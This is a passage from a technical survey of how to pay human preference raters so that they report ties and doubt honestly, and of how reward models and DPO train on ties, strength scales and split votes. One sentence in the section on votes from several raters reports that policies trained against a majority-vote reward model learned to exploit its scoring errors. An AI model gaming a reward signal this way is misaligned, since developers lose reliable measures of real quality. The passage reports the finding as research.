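|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 60% | $0.84 | $0.64 | $0.76 |
| 90% | $0.99 | $0.19 | $0.67 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0 | $0.60 |

Misreporting confidence reduces a rater's pay, on average, by the square of the gap between the stated and real confidence. Claiming certainty costs this rater 16 cents, but being off by 10 points costs only one cent, so the rule does little to discourage small exaggerations. *Elicitability* (2025) uses a payment with the same incentives, 2μy − μ², to elicit an expert's estimate μ before a clinical trial produces the result y.

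Simpler formulas can reward exaggeration. If the company paid the stated probability as a share of a dollar when A was right, and the rest of the dollar when A was wrong, a rater who was 60% sure of A would average 52 cents for saying 60% and 60 cents for saying 100%.

### Double or nothing

Shah and Zhou (2016), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a rule for raters who either answer or click "I'm not sure":

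1. The company hides G check questions at random among the other items.
2. It chooses a threshold T, the confidence above which it wants an answer.
3. The bonus starts at a fixed amount. Each correct answer to a check question multiplies it by 1/T, each skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.
4. The rater receives the bonus on top of a guaranteed minimum.

The starting amount is the largest possible bonus times T^G, so a perfect score earns exactly the maximum. With T = 0.75, three check questions, a maximum of $1 and no guaranteed minimum, the bonus starts at 42 cents:

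| Result on the three check questions | Pay |
|---|---|
| Three right | $1.00 |
| Two right, one skipped | $0.75 |
| One right, two skipped | $0.56 |
| Three skipped | $0.42 |
| Any wrong | $0 |

A rater should answer only when more than 75% sure, because this gives the highest bonus on average. Suppose a rater's other answers have left the bonus at 60 cents. Skipping keeps it at 60 cents, while answering raises it to 80 cents if the answer is right and cuts it to nothing if it is wrong. Answering therefore pays an average of 48 cents for a rater who is 60% sure and 72 cents for one who is 90% sure. The two choices pay the same on average at exactly 75%, whatever the size of the bonus. Raters don't know which items are check questions, so the same reasoning applies to every item.

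The title comes from an example with a threshold of T = 0.5, in which each right answer doubles the bonus. With that threshold, a rater comparing two answers would never gain by skipping, because they are always at least 50% sure of one of them.

Wiping out the bonus for one mistake seems harsh, but it follows from a much milder requirement. Shah and Zhou ask only that a rater who gets every attempted check question wrong should receive the minimum. They prove that no other rule meets this requirement and also makes raters skip below T and answer above it. The proof starts from a rater who is exactly T sure, and who must therefore expect the same from answering as from skipping:

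T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

If a rater gets one check question wrong and skips another, the requirement sets the bonus at zero. By the equation, the average bonus for answering the second question is then also zero. Bonuses can't be negative, so the bonus must be zero even if the second answer is right. Repeating this step for further questions shows that one error must cancel the bonus however many other answers are right.

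The rule still pays raters who skip everything more than the minimum, and Shah and Zhou prove that any rule of this kind must. If skipping everything earned only the minimum, a rater who was unsure of every answer would lose nothing by guessing.

A company that drops the requirement can add up the payments instead of multiplying them. In the example, each right answer would earn 33 cents, each skip 25 cents and each error nothing. Raters would still earn more by skipping whenever they were less than 75% sure.

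| Rater | Average pay, multiplied | Average pay, added |
|---|---|---|
| Skips everything | $0.42 | $0.75 |
| Guesses between two answers every time | $0.13 | $0.50 |
| Answers everything and is right 90% of the time | $0.73 | $0.90 |

Multiplying the payments is better at keeping money from people who do no work, but it leaves the 90% accurate rater with nothing 27% of the time, compared with 0.1% when the payments are added. Adding seems fairer for preference data, where a careful rater may reasonably dispute the answer key.

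### How the scheme did on Mechanical Turk

Shah and Zhou tested the scheme in 2013 on nine tasks, including spotting the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs, naming dog breeds and transcribing audio clips. Each task had three groups of 35 workers, for 945 pieces of work in all. The first group could skip questions and was offered the multiplied bonus. The second had to answer every question and earned a fixed amount for each correct check answer. The third also stated their confidence.

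Workers with the skip option made far fewer errors on the questions they answered, but they also answered fewer questions. The researchers therefore checked whether the smaller dataset was still better after they took majority votes among 3 to 11 workers in the five multiple-choice tasks. In most cases the skip scheme produced fewer wrong labels, often half as many or fewer. It cost about the same as ordinary pay or less.

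The experiment changed the form and the pay together, so an "I'm not sure" button might have achieved some of this without the special bonus. The bonuses were also small. In the bridge task the bonus started at 5.9 cents and could reach about 20, and in a task about heads of countries it started at a quarter of a cent. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. They don't expect workers to understand the incentives fully after a few tasks, and they don't expect moderate changes in the amounts to alter the results much. The combination of form and pay evidently worked, but workers may have been responding more to the general warning about mistakes than to the threshold.

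### Asking for degrees of confidence

A skip records only that the rater was below the threshold. The third group of workers could say more. In the bridge task, their bonus changed as follows:

| Answer | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Absolutely sure" | × 1.5 | × 0 |
| "Moderately sure" | × 1.4 | × 0.5 |
| "I don't know" | × 1 | × 1 |

Given these numbers, a worker earns the most on average by choosing "I don't know" when less than 56% sure, "moderately sure" between 56% and 83%, and "absolutely sure" above that. Workers were right more often when they claimed more confidence.

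The middle level would be useful for preference data because many comparisons probably fall there. A forced choice would record a 65% lean as a win, and a skip option with a 75% threshold would leave it out. However, Shah and Zhou note that each extra level takes workers more time and makes their answers noisier, and they leave the best number of levels as an open problem.

### Raters who dislike risk

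These thresholds apply only if raters care solely about their average pay. Someone who dislikes risk will skip more often. If a rater values money by its square root, so that four times the bonus feels only twice as good, the 75% threshold rises to 87% (√0.75). The data would then show more doubt than the rater has, much as cautious Mechanical Turk workers seem to overuse "don't know".

Shah and Zhou derive a corrected payment that restores the threshold, but to use it the company would have to know how each rater values money. They also argue that the problem is minor because workers complete tens to hundreds of small tasks a day, so good and bad luck average out. That argument is weaker if the bonus makes up much of a rater's income, or if a few bad results can end the rater's work.

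### What to use when there is no answer key

Shah and Zhou designed their scheme for questions with one correct answer, and they mention subjective preferences as a case where known answers may not exist. A company could still use the scheme for comparisons that depend on a checkable fact. For other comparisons, it would need a substitute for the known answers.

One substitute is a set of comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes a method for selecting such comparisons as check questions. These questions can catch careless raters, although raters can collude by sharing the answers. They are less useful for getting raters to admit doubt, because if every check question has an obvious winner, a rater who sees a close comparison can tell that it isn't one. The rater can then guess without risk, so the incentive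 to skip disappears on the comparisons where doubt is most likely.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) instead pairs answers from two models, one known to be better, and treats a user's preference for the better model's answers as a sign of careful judgement. The method filters and weights the data but doesn't set pay. Using it for pay would penalise raters who correctly chose the weaker model's answer when it was the better one, so it would be fair only as an average over many comparisons.

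A third option is to draw one expert at random from a panel for each check question and count that expert's choice as correct. A rater's confidence in A would then be the share of experts they expect to choose A. Under the 75% threshold, a rater who expects a 60–40 split should skip, even if they have no doubt about their own choice. This could be a good way to find contested comparisons, but it would mix up the rater's own doubt with disagreement among experts.

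Forecasters have responded well to similar incentives. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a trial by Karger and colleagues (2021) with 1,284 online participants and ten forecasting tasks. Some participants learned that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of people with an excellent record. This group made significantly more accurate forecasts than participants whose pay didn't depend on their answers. But forecasters and experts are trying to predict the same event, whereas a rater and an expert may want different things from an answer.

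### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers. Unlike payment for simple agreement, it can subtract the agreement that would occur anyway. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a rater gains a point for giving the same answer as a colleague to the same question, and loses a point if that answer also matches the colleague's answer to a different question.

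In the 100 comparisons from the discussion of kappa, 60 clear and 40 close, the longer answer appears on the left half the time.

| What both raters do | Match on the same comparison | Match on different comparisons | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the clear ones, flip coins on the close ones | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Always click the left answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Judge the clear ones, pick the longer answer on the close ones | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
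| Always pick the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

When raters are paid simply for agreeing, always clicking left regardless of what they think is an equilibrium, because once everyone does it, nobody gains by stopping. Subtracting the agreement expected by chance makes this strategy worthless. But raters who all follow the same rule about response length earn more than honest raters, even if they ignore quality completely. The proofs that honesty pays best assume that raters have only their own judgement to go on, and length gives them something else to coordinate on.

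*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a remedy by Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) that also asks people for the shortcut answer and removes its influence from the score. This could work for length, but for a cue such as a confident tone, the company would first have to suspect that raters were using it.

Ties would also be hard to reward under this kind of scoring. In Hui and Berberich's experiment, raters agreed on which pairs were tied barely more often than chance would predict, so a rater who honestly reported a tie would earn almost nothing and would have little financial reason to report one rather than guess.

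Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a peer-prediction payment specifically for comparisons. Three answers to the same prompt, A, B and C, go to three raters:

- The first rater compares A with B and chooses A.
- The second compares C with B, and the third compares C with A.
- The first rater earns two points if C beats B but loses to A, loses two points if C loses to B but beats A, and gets nothing otherwise.

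If A is better than B, a third answer is more likely to beat B than to beat A, so an honest choice earns points on average. The company doesn't need an answer key or to know how often people choose each answer, but it may have to collect up to six times as many comparisons to form the necessary sets of three.

The payment encourages honest choices but doesn't let raters express doubt, since each must name a winner. The mathematics assumes that no two answers are exactly equal. It also treats every rater's choice as a random draw from the same probabilities, which rules out lasting differences in taste. Chen, Feng and Yu tested the payment on existing data about people's preferences for sushi and music. Honest choices earned more than false ones even though the data didn't fit all the assumptions, but nobody in the test was responding to the payment. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*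 (2026) extends peer prediction to full rankings and has the same limitation, since its human data are also existing rankings of sushi.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, and it pays separately for accurate predictions. The score for an answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share:

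| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 50% | 45% | -0.11 |
| B is better | 30% | 25% | -0.18 |
| Tie | 20% | 30% | 0.41 |

Here "tie" pays best, although most raters chose something else. Paying raters simply for agreeing would have favoured A. In theory, honest answers earn more because people treat their own opinion as evidence about others' opinions. A rater who sees a tie will therefore expect "tie" to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the other raters predict.

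This requires raters to start with the same beliefs about the population, revise them sensibly in light of their own opinion, and trust that everyone else is honest. It also requires many raters, but most comparisons get only one label. Stating percentages for every comparison would add considerably to the raters' work. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* explains that early peer prediction instead assumed that both the company and the raters already knew how the raters' opinions were related.

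Experiments with real people have given these schemes little support. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* reviews more than 25 of them and advises against using them in science, policy or business yet, because the evidence is "sparse and weak". It attributes this to their complexity, since an incentive can't work if people don't understand how their answers affect their pay. In one experiment it covers, by Gao and colleagues (2014), Mechanical Turk workers gave more truthful answers when the researchers simply asked them than when peer prediction set their pay.

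### Bonuses and lotteries

Peer prediction usually guarantees only that honest answers earn the highest average score. That is not enough if the company pays a bonus above a certain score or drops the lowest scorers. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two questions, in which the score can range from -1 to 1. If two honest raters agree 80% of the time and choose each answer equally often, each has a 2% chance of scoring -1. A rater who always gives the same answer can never score -1, so someone who fears being dropped for the lowest score would be safer doing that than answering honestly.

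Zhang and colleagues look for schemes with a stronger property, which they call stochastic dominance. An honest rater must be at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any score cut-off the company chooses. Honesty is then the best choice for anyone who prefers a higher score, including people who dislike risk. They find that no existing scheme has this property without strong assumptions, and they propose two ways to achieve it.

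The first uses a rater's score to set their chance of winning a fixed prize. A score halfway between the lowest and highest possible gives a 50% chance. Honesty maximises the chance of winning, but luck has a large effect on pay. For simple agreement over 100 questions, a single lottery makes pay ten times less sensitive to a rater's effort, relative to random variation. Splitting the questions into groups and holding a lottery for each recovers some of that sensitivity.

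The second, called enforced agreement, fixes in advance how many times each answer should appear. If the target is 50 As and 50 Bs and a rater chooses A 60 times, the program changes ten randomly selected As to Bs before comparing the answers with a colleague's. A rater therefore gains nothing by choosing the popular answer more often. In simulations with two labels, based on data about chemical compounds, enforced agreement was usually more sensitive to a rater's effort than the other schemes with stochastic dominance. But it has stochastic dominance only for questions with two possible answers, so a company that added a "tie" button would lose that guarantee. In simulations with four labels for the mood of tweets, the most sensitive scheme with stochastic dominance was a lottery version of the peer truth serum, which pays more for matching a colleague on a rarer answer.

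### Paying raters for consistency

Liu and colleagues, whose work on preference raters is closest to the case at hand, model careful and careless raters and compare two ways of telling them apart. In the first, an expert judges some of the same comparisons. If careful raters and experts both split 60–40 on a comparison, a careful rater will match the expert 52% of the time, while a rater who flips a coin will match 50% of the time. For three of the four preference datasets they examined, a company would need to check at least 100 to 500 comparisons per rater to distinguish good work from bad reasonably well.

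The second way is to repeat comparisons and see whether the rater makes the same choice. If η is the share of comparisons the rater judges carefully and δ measures how much a careful rater wavers, then

chance of the same choice = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

When δ is 0.02, the value used in the main payment calculations, a fully careful rater repeats 99% of choices and a rater who flips a coin repeats 50%. Far fewer checks are then enough, and the company doesn't need experts or an answer key.

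The low value of δ is a weakness when the aim is to bring out doubt. The ten raters who repeated their comparisons for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the same answer 68% of the time. A company that assumed a δ of 0.02 would conclude from the formula that the raters had been careful with only 37% of the comparisons, when they may have read everything carefully and found many of the answers close in quality.

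Paying raters for consistency would make this misreading cost them money. If a bonus requires the same choice on at least 18 of 20 repeats, a careful rater who repeats 80% of choices will earn it about one time in five. A rater who always picks the longer answer will earn it every time. It wouldn't help to have raters predict whether they will make the same choice again and pay them by a proper scoring rule, because they could claim certainty and then guarantee the same choice with a habit such as always picking the longer answer.

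Liu and colleagues also compare a bonus for passing a cut-off with pay that rises steadily with the share of consistent answers. They measure how far each falls short of what the company could achieve if it could observe raters' care directly. Quadrupling the number of repeats cuts the shortfall to about a quarter with rising pay, but only to a little under half with a bonus. The difference arises because raters dislike uncertain pay and the company has to compensate them for it. If raters didn't mind risk, the right rising payment would eliminate the shortfall with any number of repeats. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, bonuses work better when the company wants a lot of effort, but their model assumes that raters don't mind risk.

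These results concern how carefully raters work. The model allows only two answers, so it can't show whether either form of pay would make raters more willing to call a tie. The calculations use existing preference datasets, and nobody was paid under the proposed contracts.

### What raters would have to accept

Several of these schemes put risks on workers that the company could bear more easily. A rater can lose a whole bonus because one answer key was wrong, or earn less than an equally careful colleague because of a lottery. A rater who is sure of every answer, but has a 5% chance of honestly disagreeing with each key, would lose the multiplied bonus 14% of the time if there were three check questions.

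A company can limit the damage by setting the guaranteed minimum at a decent wage and paying the bonus on top. In Shah and Zhou's formula, the minimum doesn't affect when a rater who cares about average pay should skip. Raters should also be able to challenge the answer key, though this is difficult under peer prediction because the "key" is another rater's opinion.

An hourly wage pays raters the same whether they answer "unsure" or pick a winner, and they can understand it without a worked example. It gives them no reason to study a close comparison for longer, so the company would still need to check their effort. The company could use comparisons with obvious winners to catch people who click at random, and accept "unsure" on any other comparison.

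## Which forms and training methods keep ties and doubt usable?

A recorded tie affects the finished model only if the developer trains on it, and many developers don't. For Llama 3, Meta collected four strengths of preference, from "significantly better" to "marginally better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta then treated the top two levels as the same and discarded the rest. Training on ties, or on the split of votes between several raters, usually makes a reward model's margins more realistic. The effect on accuracy is smaller and less consistent. In most experiments a program or an AI model assigned the ties, so it's unclear how well the methods would work with ties recorded by human raters.

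### Three ways to count a tie

A developer can drop a tie, count it as half a win for each answer, or use a formula in which a tie is a separate outcome. A dropped tie has no effect on the two answers' scores, while a half-win pulls them together. For example, if answer A scores 2.20 higher than answer B, the model gives A a 90% chance of winning, and a half-win pushes that margin down with a strength of 0.40 (0.90 − 0.50).

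The statisticians Rao and Kupper published a formula with ties in 1967. It assumes that people call a tie when the difference they perceive falls below a threshold. If d is the margin in favour of A, then

P(A wins) = 1/(1 + ν × exp(−d))

The chance that B wins has the same form with +d, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. The tie parameter ν sets how readily people call ties. At ν = 1 there are no ties, and the formula is the same as the Bradley–Terry formula. At ν = 3, equally good answers tie half the time. With the same ν and a margin of 2.20, A wins 75% of the time, B wins 4%, and 21% are ties. Davidson's 1970 formula also has a tie parameter but keeps the ratio of A's wins to B's wins the same as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

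Suppose 45 of 100 raters choose A, 25 choose B and 30 call a tie:

| Treatment of the ties | Margin | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.59 | A wins 64%, B wins 36% |
| Half a win each | 0.41 | A wins 60%, B wins 40% |
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 1.91 | 0.45 | A wins 45%, B wins 25%, 30% ties |
| Davidson | 0.59 | A wins 45%, B wins 25%, 30% ties |

Davidson's margin matches the one without ties only because the example fits the tie parameter to a single pair. Developers normally use one tie parameter for all pairs, so a pair with unusually many ties gets a smaller margin.

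None of these treatments distinguishes raters who find two responses equal from raters who disagree about which is better. If 100 raters all call a tie on one pair, and on another pair 50 firmly choose A and 50 firmly choose B, counting each tie as half a win for each response gives both pairs a margin of zero. A model with one shared tie parameter would also predict the same share of ties for both pairs.

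Liu, Pan and colleagues argue against tie parameters because a reward model has to score answers, not predict how often people call ties, and because a form with more levels would need more parameters. They instead give each option a number, such as 0.5 for a tie and 0.75 for "slightly better", and train on it as a soft label. This works if the numbers match, on average, the share of people who prefer the answer. But if everyone finds A slightly better, the label is 0.75 even though 100% of people prefer A. They suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer, which turns the question into a prediction about other people.

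### What happened when models trained on ties

The clearest results on overconfidence come from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. A language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic measure scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. The researchers then trained models with DPO and tested them on new pairs built in the same way. These are the results with the weakest of three penalties for moving away from the starting model:

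| Training | Average margin on clear pairs | Spread of margins on tied pairs (standard deviation) | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 | 87% | 33% |
| Ordinary DPO, with tied pairs labelled as wins | 2.4 | 4.8 | 72% | 62% |
| DPO with Rao–Kupper ties | 2.9 | 1.3 | 75% | 72% |

The model trained only on clear pairs predicted a preference with near certainty for most tied pairs. Filtering close comparisons out of the training data can therefore make a model overconfident on later ones.

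Labelling the tied pairs as wins reduced this overconfidence but made the translations worse. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions avoided that loss, reaching about the same quality as training on clear pairs alone while changing the starting model less. On a true 50–50 pair, ideal DPO training leaves the relative odds of the two answers unchanged, so a tie between the two sourdough answers would not train the assistant to hedge more or less often than before.

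Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out what happens if people who would have called a tie must choose at random. In the example with ν = 3 and a margin of 2.20, A wins 75% of comparisons outright and half of the 21% that were ties, for a total of 86%, so an ordinary reward model learns a margin of 1.79. The paper calls this shrinkage a bias, but 86% is the correct share of forced choices for A, so the smaller margin is wrong only if the developer wants the margin from the tie formula.

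They also propose a correction for datasets without ties, which raised a very small model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 53% to as much as 60%. The gain probably doesn't come from recovering the lost margin, because in the example the corrected loss is lowest at a margin of 1.43, which is even further from 2.20.

In another experiment, Liu, Ge and Zhu had two AI models look for ties in more than 160,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. Llama 3 found 847 (about 0.5%) and Qwen2 found 3,553 (about 2%), whereas people usually call ties in 10% to 25% of comparisons. DPO with a tie parameter did better against ordinary DPO as the share of ties in the training data grew. An AI model judged the results, and the researchers name the lack of ties labeled by people as their main limitation.

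Liu, Pan and colleagues tested half-wins on small reward models. A larger reward model supplied the probability that each answer was better, and a simulation turned these probabilities into labels. The Llama model scored 76.7% on RewardBench with two options, 80.2% with a tie option added, and 81.0% with five levels. The Gemma model rose from 82.4% to 85.8% with the tie option, and five levels brought no further gain.

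They then fixed the number of comparisons at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. The loss in this table measures how far a model's probabilities were from the larger model's. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.69.

| Share of ties | Llama, RewardBench | Llama, loss | Gemma, RewardBench | Gemma, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 1.04 | 83.2% | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7% | 0.33 | 84.9% | 0.60 |
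| 50% | 75.5% | 0.42 | 82.8% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 0.53 | 82.4% | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2% | 0.69 | 49.3% | 0.69 |

Ties making up as much as 75% of the data hardly changed accuracy on RewardBench but greatly reduced the loss. Without ties, both models picked the right answer in more than 92% of held-out comparisons from the training dataset but had a higher loss than a model that always predicts 50%, so they were evidently far too confident.

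The simulation probably explains much of this. With three options, it gave every win to the answer the larger model preferred, so the wins alone contained no conflicting labels to limit the margins. In the earlier test with two options, it sometimes gave the win to the other answer, and the loss was almost the same with or without ties.

*When Labelers Stay Silent*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, makes the strongest claim for ties. Its method lets labellers mark ties, sorts them into "both good" and "both bad", and uses them in training. Its abstract reports that, with this method, labels from small AI models produced better-aligned models than labels from human experts or from large AI models that had to choose. It also reports gains from finding ties in existing datasets without relabelling them.

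The small models could call ties and the expert labellers they beat apparently could not, so the comparison changes the labeller, the form and the training method all at once. It therefore doesn't show that small models judge better than people. A fairer test would also let the experts mark ties and would train on those ties in the same way.

Ties may also make a reward model rely less on the shared cues that raters use when they guess. If a rater calls a tie between a long and a short answer of equal quality, counting it as half a win for each answer reduces any bonus that the reward model gives for length. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about another ICML paper, proposes using ties to weaken features that merely correlate with quality. This requires raters who don't mistake the feature for quality themselves. If they call ties only when two answers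 look equally impressive, training on those ties can't teach the model to distinguish quality from impressiveness.

### What a strength scale adds

Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of strength scales because people supplied the strengths. The form offered three strengths of preference for each answer and an option for when neither answer was valid. The researchers left out an "equal" option to stop raters from avoiding a choice. Three to five people usually judged each pair.

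Nvidia removed much of the doubt before training. It kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and averaged them. It excluded 10% of pairs because even those three differed too much, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. Agreement, measured with a kappa that penalises large differences more, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. The final dataset had 7,118 pairs and few close calls. In the translation experiment, this kind of selection left DPO nearly certain about ties.

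The researchers then compared three losses. The ordinary loss ignores the strength of the preference. The "margin" loss requires a larger gap between the scores when the preference is stronger, and the "scaled" loss multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The middle columns below show how strongly each loss still pushes the scores apart once the gap reaches 2.20.

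| Loss | Push from "slightly better" | Push from "much better" | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 0.10 | 91.5 |
| Margin | 0.23 | 0.69 | 91.5 |
| Scaled | 0.10 | 0.30 | 92.7 |

The scaled loss used the strengths best, but the gain was small. When the researchers trained language models directly with DPO versions of the three losses, the results on three benchmarks were nearly identical.

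All of these losses keep pushing the margin upwards without limit, so none of them treats a slight preference as a doubtful one. The margin loss pushes harder even for "slightly better". A soft label of 75% for a slight preference would stop the push at a margin of 1.10. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, so their results can't show which loss best represents how sure people are.

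The strength of a rater's preference gives some information about whether others will agree. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) held back one rater's judgement at a time in HelpSteer3. When all the other raters favoured the same answer, the stronger their preferences were, the more likely the held-back rater was to favour it too. The test covered only comparisons where the other raters agreed, and it doesn't establish how likely agreement is at each strength.

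Slight preferences may include more guesses than stronger ones. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second answer won 56% of the slight preferences but 52% of the stronger ones. Raters who guess may favour the answer they read last, although stronger models may also have written more of the second answers.

People also use scales differently. When Zhao and colleagues had specialists score paintings one at a time, the share of scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% for one specialist to 81% for another. One rater's "much better" may therefore mean the same as another's "slightly better", so a developer would need to adjust for each rater's habits before treating strengths as probabilities.

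### Votes from several raters

With several votes per pair, a developer can train on soft labels instead of majority votes. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, using human judgements from MultiPref and HelpSteer3. They trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on PPE-P, a collection of human preferences. Always predicting 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better).

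| Training labels | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: Brier | HelpSteer3: accuracy | HelpSteer3: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes | 57.1% | 0.295 | 60.3% | 0.285 |
| Soft labels | 59.3% | 0.236 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| Soft labels and two anchors | 58.2% | 0.239 | 61.4% | 0.246 |

The models trained on majority votes gave worse probabilities than a constant 50%, even though they picked the preferred answer more often than not. Soft labels improved the probabilities on both datasets without lowering accuracy. On RewardBench, however, where each comparison has a designated better answer, soft labels from MultiPref gave 71.7% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for majority votes.

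An ordinary reward model can represent a split vote only by bringing two scores closer together. The variance-aware model in the last row of the table gives each answer an average score and a spread. If answer A's average is one point above B's, the model gives A a 76% chance of winning when both spreads are 1 and a 59% chance when both are 3. A developer could then distinguish a small difference in quality from a large difference that divides people.

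Comparisons alone don't determine the spreads, because doubling every average and every spread leaves the predicted chances the same. Fang, Han and colleagues solve this with two extra labels, or anchors, for each answer. One records whether its quality is above a low threshold, and the other whether it is above a high one. Knowing the chance of passing each threshold is enough to calculate both the average and the spread.

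The version in the table took its anchors from an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This version reached 80.4% on RewardBench with MultiPref and 83.8% with HelpSteer3, well above the models without anchors. Some of that gain may come from the judge's knowledge rather than from modelling the spread, because the ordinary models didn't receive the anchor labels.

The type of label also mattered in reinforcement learning. Language models trained against the majority-vote reward model soon got worse because they learned to exploit errors in its scores. Those trained against a variance-aware model without anchors also soon got worse, but training against the version with anchors stayed stable. Another reward model scored the results, so it's unclear whether people would have noticed the same difference.

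Collecting several votes is expensive, so some researchers simulate them. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked Llama 3 to judge each training pair ten times. They used the votes to set the gap that the loss requires between the two scores:

required gap = |votes for A − 5|/5

A 10–0 vote requires a gap of 1, a 7–3 vote requires 0.4, and a 5–5 vote requires none. An evenly split pair therefore gets the ordinary loss for a hard label, while a unanimous pair gets a stronger push. The formula ignores which answer the simulated voters preferred, so if all ten disagree with the human rater, the loss pushes harder towards the human's choice.

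The researchers tested the method on 150 pairs. Three people estimated how many out of ten would prefer each answer, and the researchers measured the correlation between the reward model's predictions and the average estimate. For prompts with several good answers, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63. For near-paraphrases, it rose only from 0.63 to 0.65, and there were only 26 such pairs. Because the target was three people's guess about ten others, the test shows a modest improvement in matching expected opinion but gives no direct evidence about actual votes.

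Inferring ties from single hard labels seems to recover even less. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the chance that each labelled pair is really a tie. On MultiPref, the average estimate was 8.1% for pairs on which all raters agreed, 9.0% for pairs on which they disagreed and 10.0% for pairs that most raters had called ties. These averages rise in the expected order, but the differences are too small to identify many individual ties.

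### Do ties hide real differences?

The main objection to recording ties is that a closer look might have found a winner. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found that this was often true of an AI judge's ties. GPT-5 scored answers one at a time from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so two answers to the same prompt often got the same score.

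Landesberg then showed GPT-5 pairs of answers side by side and let it choose A, B or a tie. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 had earlier given both answers the same score, but one was better according to separate reference scores. GPT-5 now picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, and its accuracy was 78.5%. Accuracy ranged from 66.3% for pairs with close reference scores to 94.1% for pairs with reference scores far apart.

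Equal scores can therefore leave out a lot of information, but this isn't strong evidence against a "tie" button. GPT-5 had a tie option in the side-by-side test too, but there it could compare the answers directly. The 3,662 pairs also exclude those with equal reference scores, where naming a winner would have been a mistake.

People show a similar pattern. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs whose answers had the same helpfulness score. Some of this consistency could be due to chance, because Nvidia kept the three most similar judgements, which can match even when raters choose at random.

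A developer can keep the direction of a judge's preference without treating it as certain. If the judge is right about 78.5% of such pairs, a soft label of 78.5% gives a margin of 1.30. To find that percentage, the developer needs some pairs with known answers or a good estimate of the judge's confidence. Landesberg found that asking GPT-5 for a probability gave an average calibration error of 12 points, compared with 27 points for its token probabilities.

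### What each form captures and costs

| Form | What it captures | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tie" option | Answers that seem equal | Whether the rater found them equal or couldn't tell | Little or no extra time |
| Strength scale | How large the difference seems | How sure the rater is | One choice, plus adjustment for each rater's habits |
| Confidence question | How sure the rater feels | Overclaiming, and disagreement among confident raters | One more question per comparison |
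| Several raters | Disagreement between people | A cue that all the raters share | Three to five times as many judgements |
| Written reasons | What the rater looked at | Doubt the rater chooses not to mention | Writing time for every comparison |
| Repeated items | Raters who change their minds | Guesses that follow a habit | About 5% more items, with at least 15 repeats per rater |

Using several raters per pair is the best-supported method, because the tests of soft labels used real human votes. Few public datasets have several raters per pair. MultiPref does, and *Whose Gold?* found that the two specialists agreed with each other, and the two ordinary raters also agreed with each other, on only 27.6% of its pairs. A single label per pair would hide a lot of disagreement in such data.

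Written reasons are harder to use. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a judging model to write a reason before naming the better answer. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for the same kind of model trained only on which answer had won. They caution that the dataset was small and the reasons had no fixed structure. Reasons may still help a person checking the labels. A remark such as "I couldn't check the baking advice" would show that the annotator lacked knowledge, not that the answers were tied, but the developer would have to turn such remarks into a label before using them in training.

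Adding questions can also change the answers. *SAM Audio* (2025), which describes a model for separating sounds, had people score two recordings and say which they preferred. Agreement improved, but each item took about two minutes, compared with one minute for a preference alone. The preference question also made the gap between the two scores about 0.15 points larger on average. People may have listened more carefully or adjusted their scores to fit their choice.

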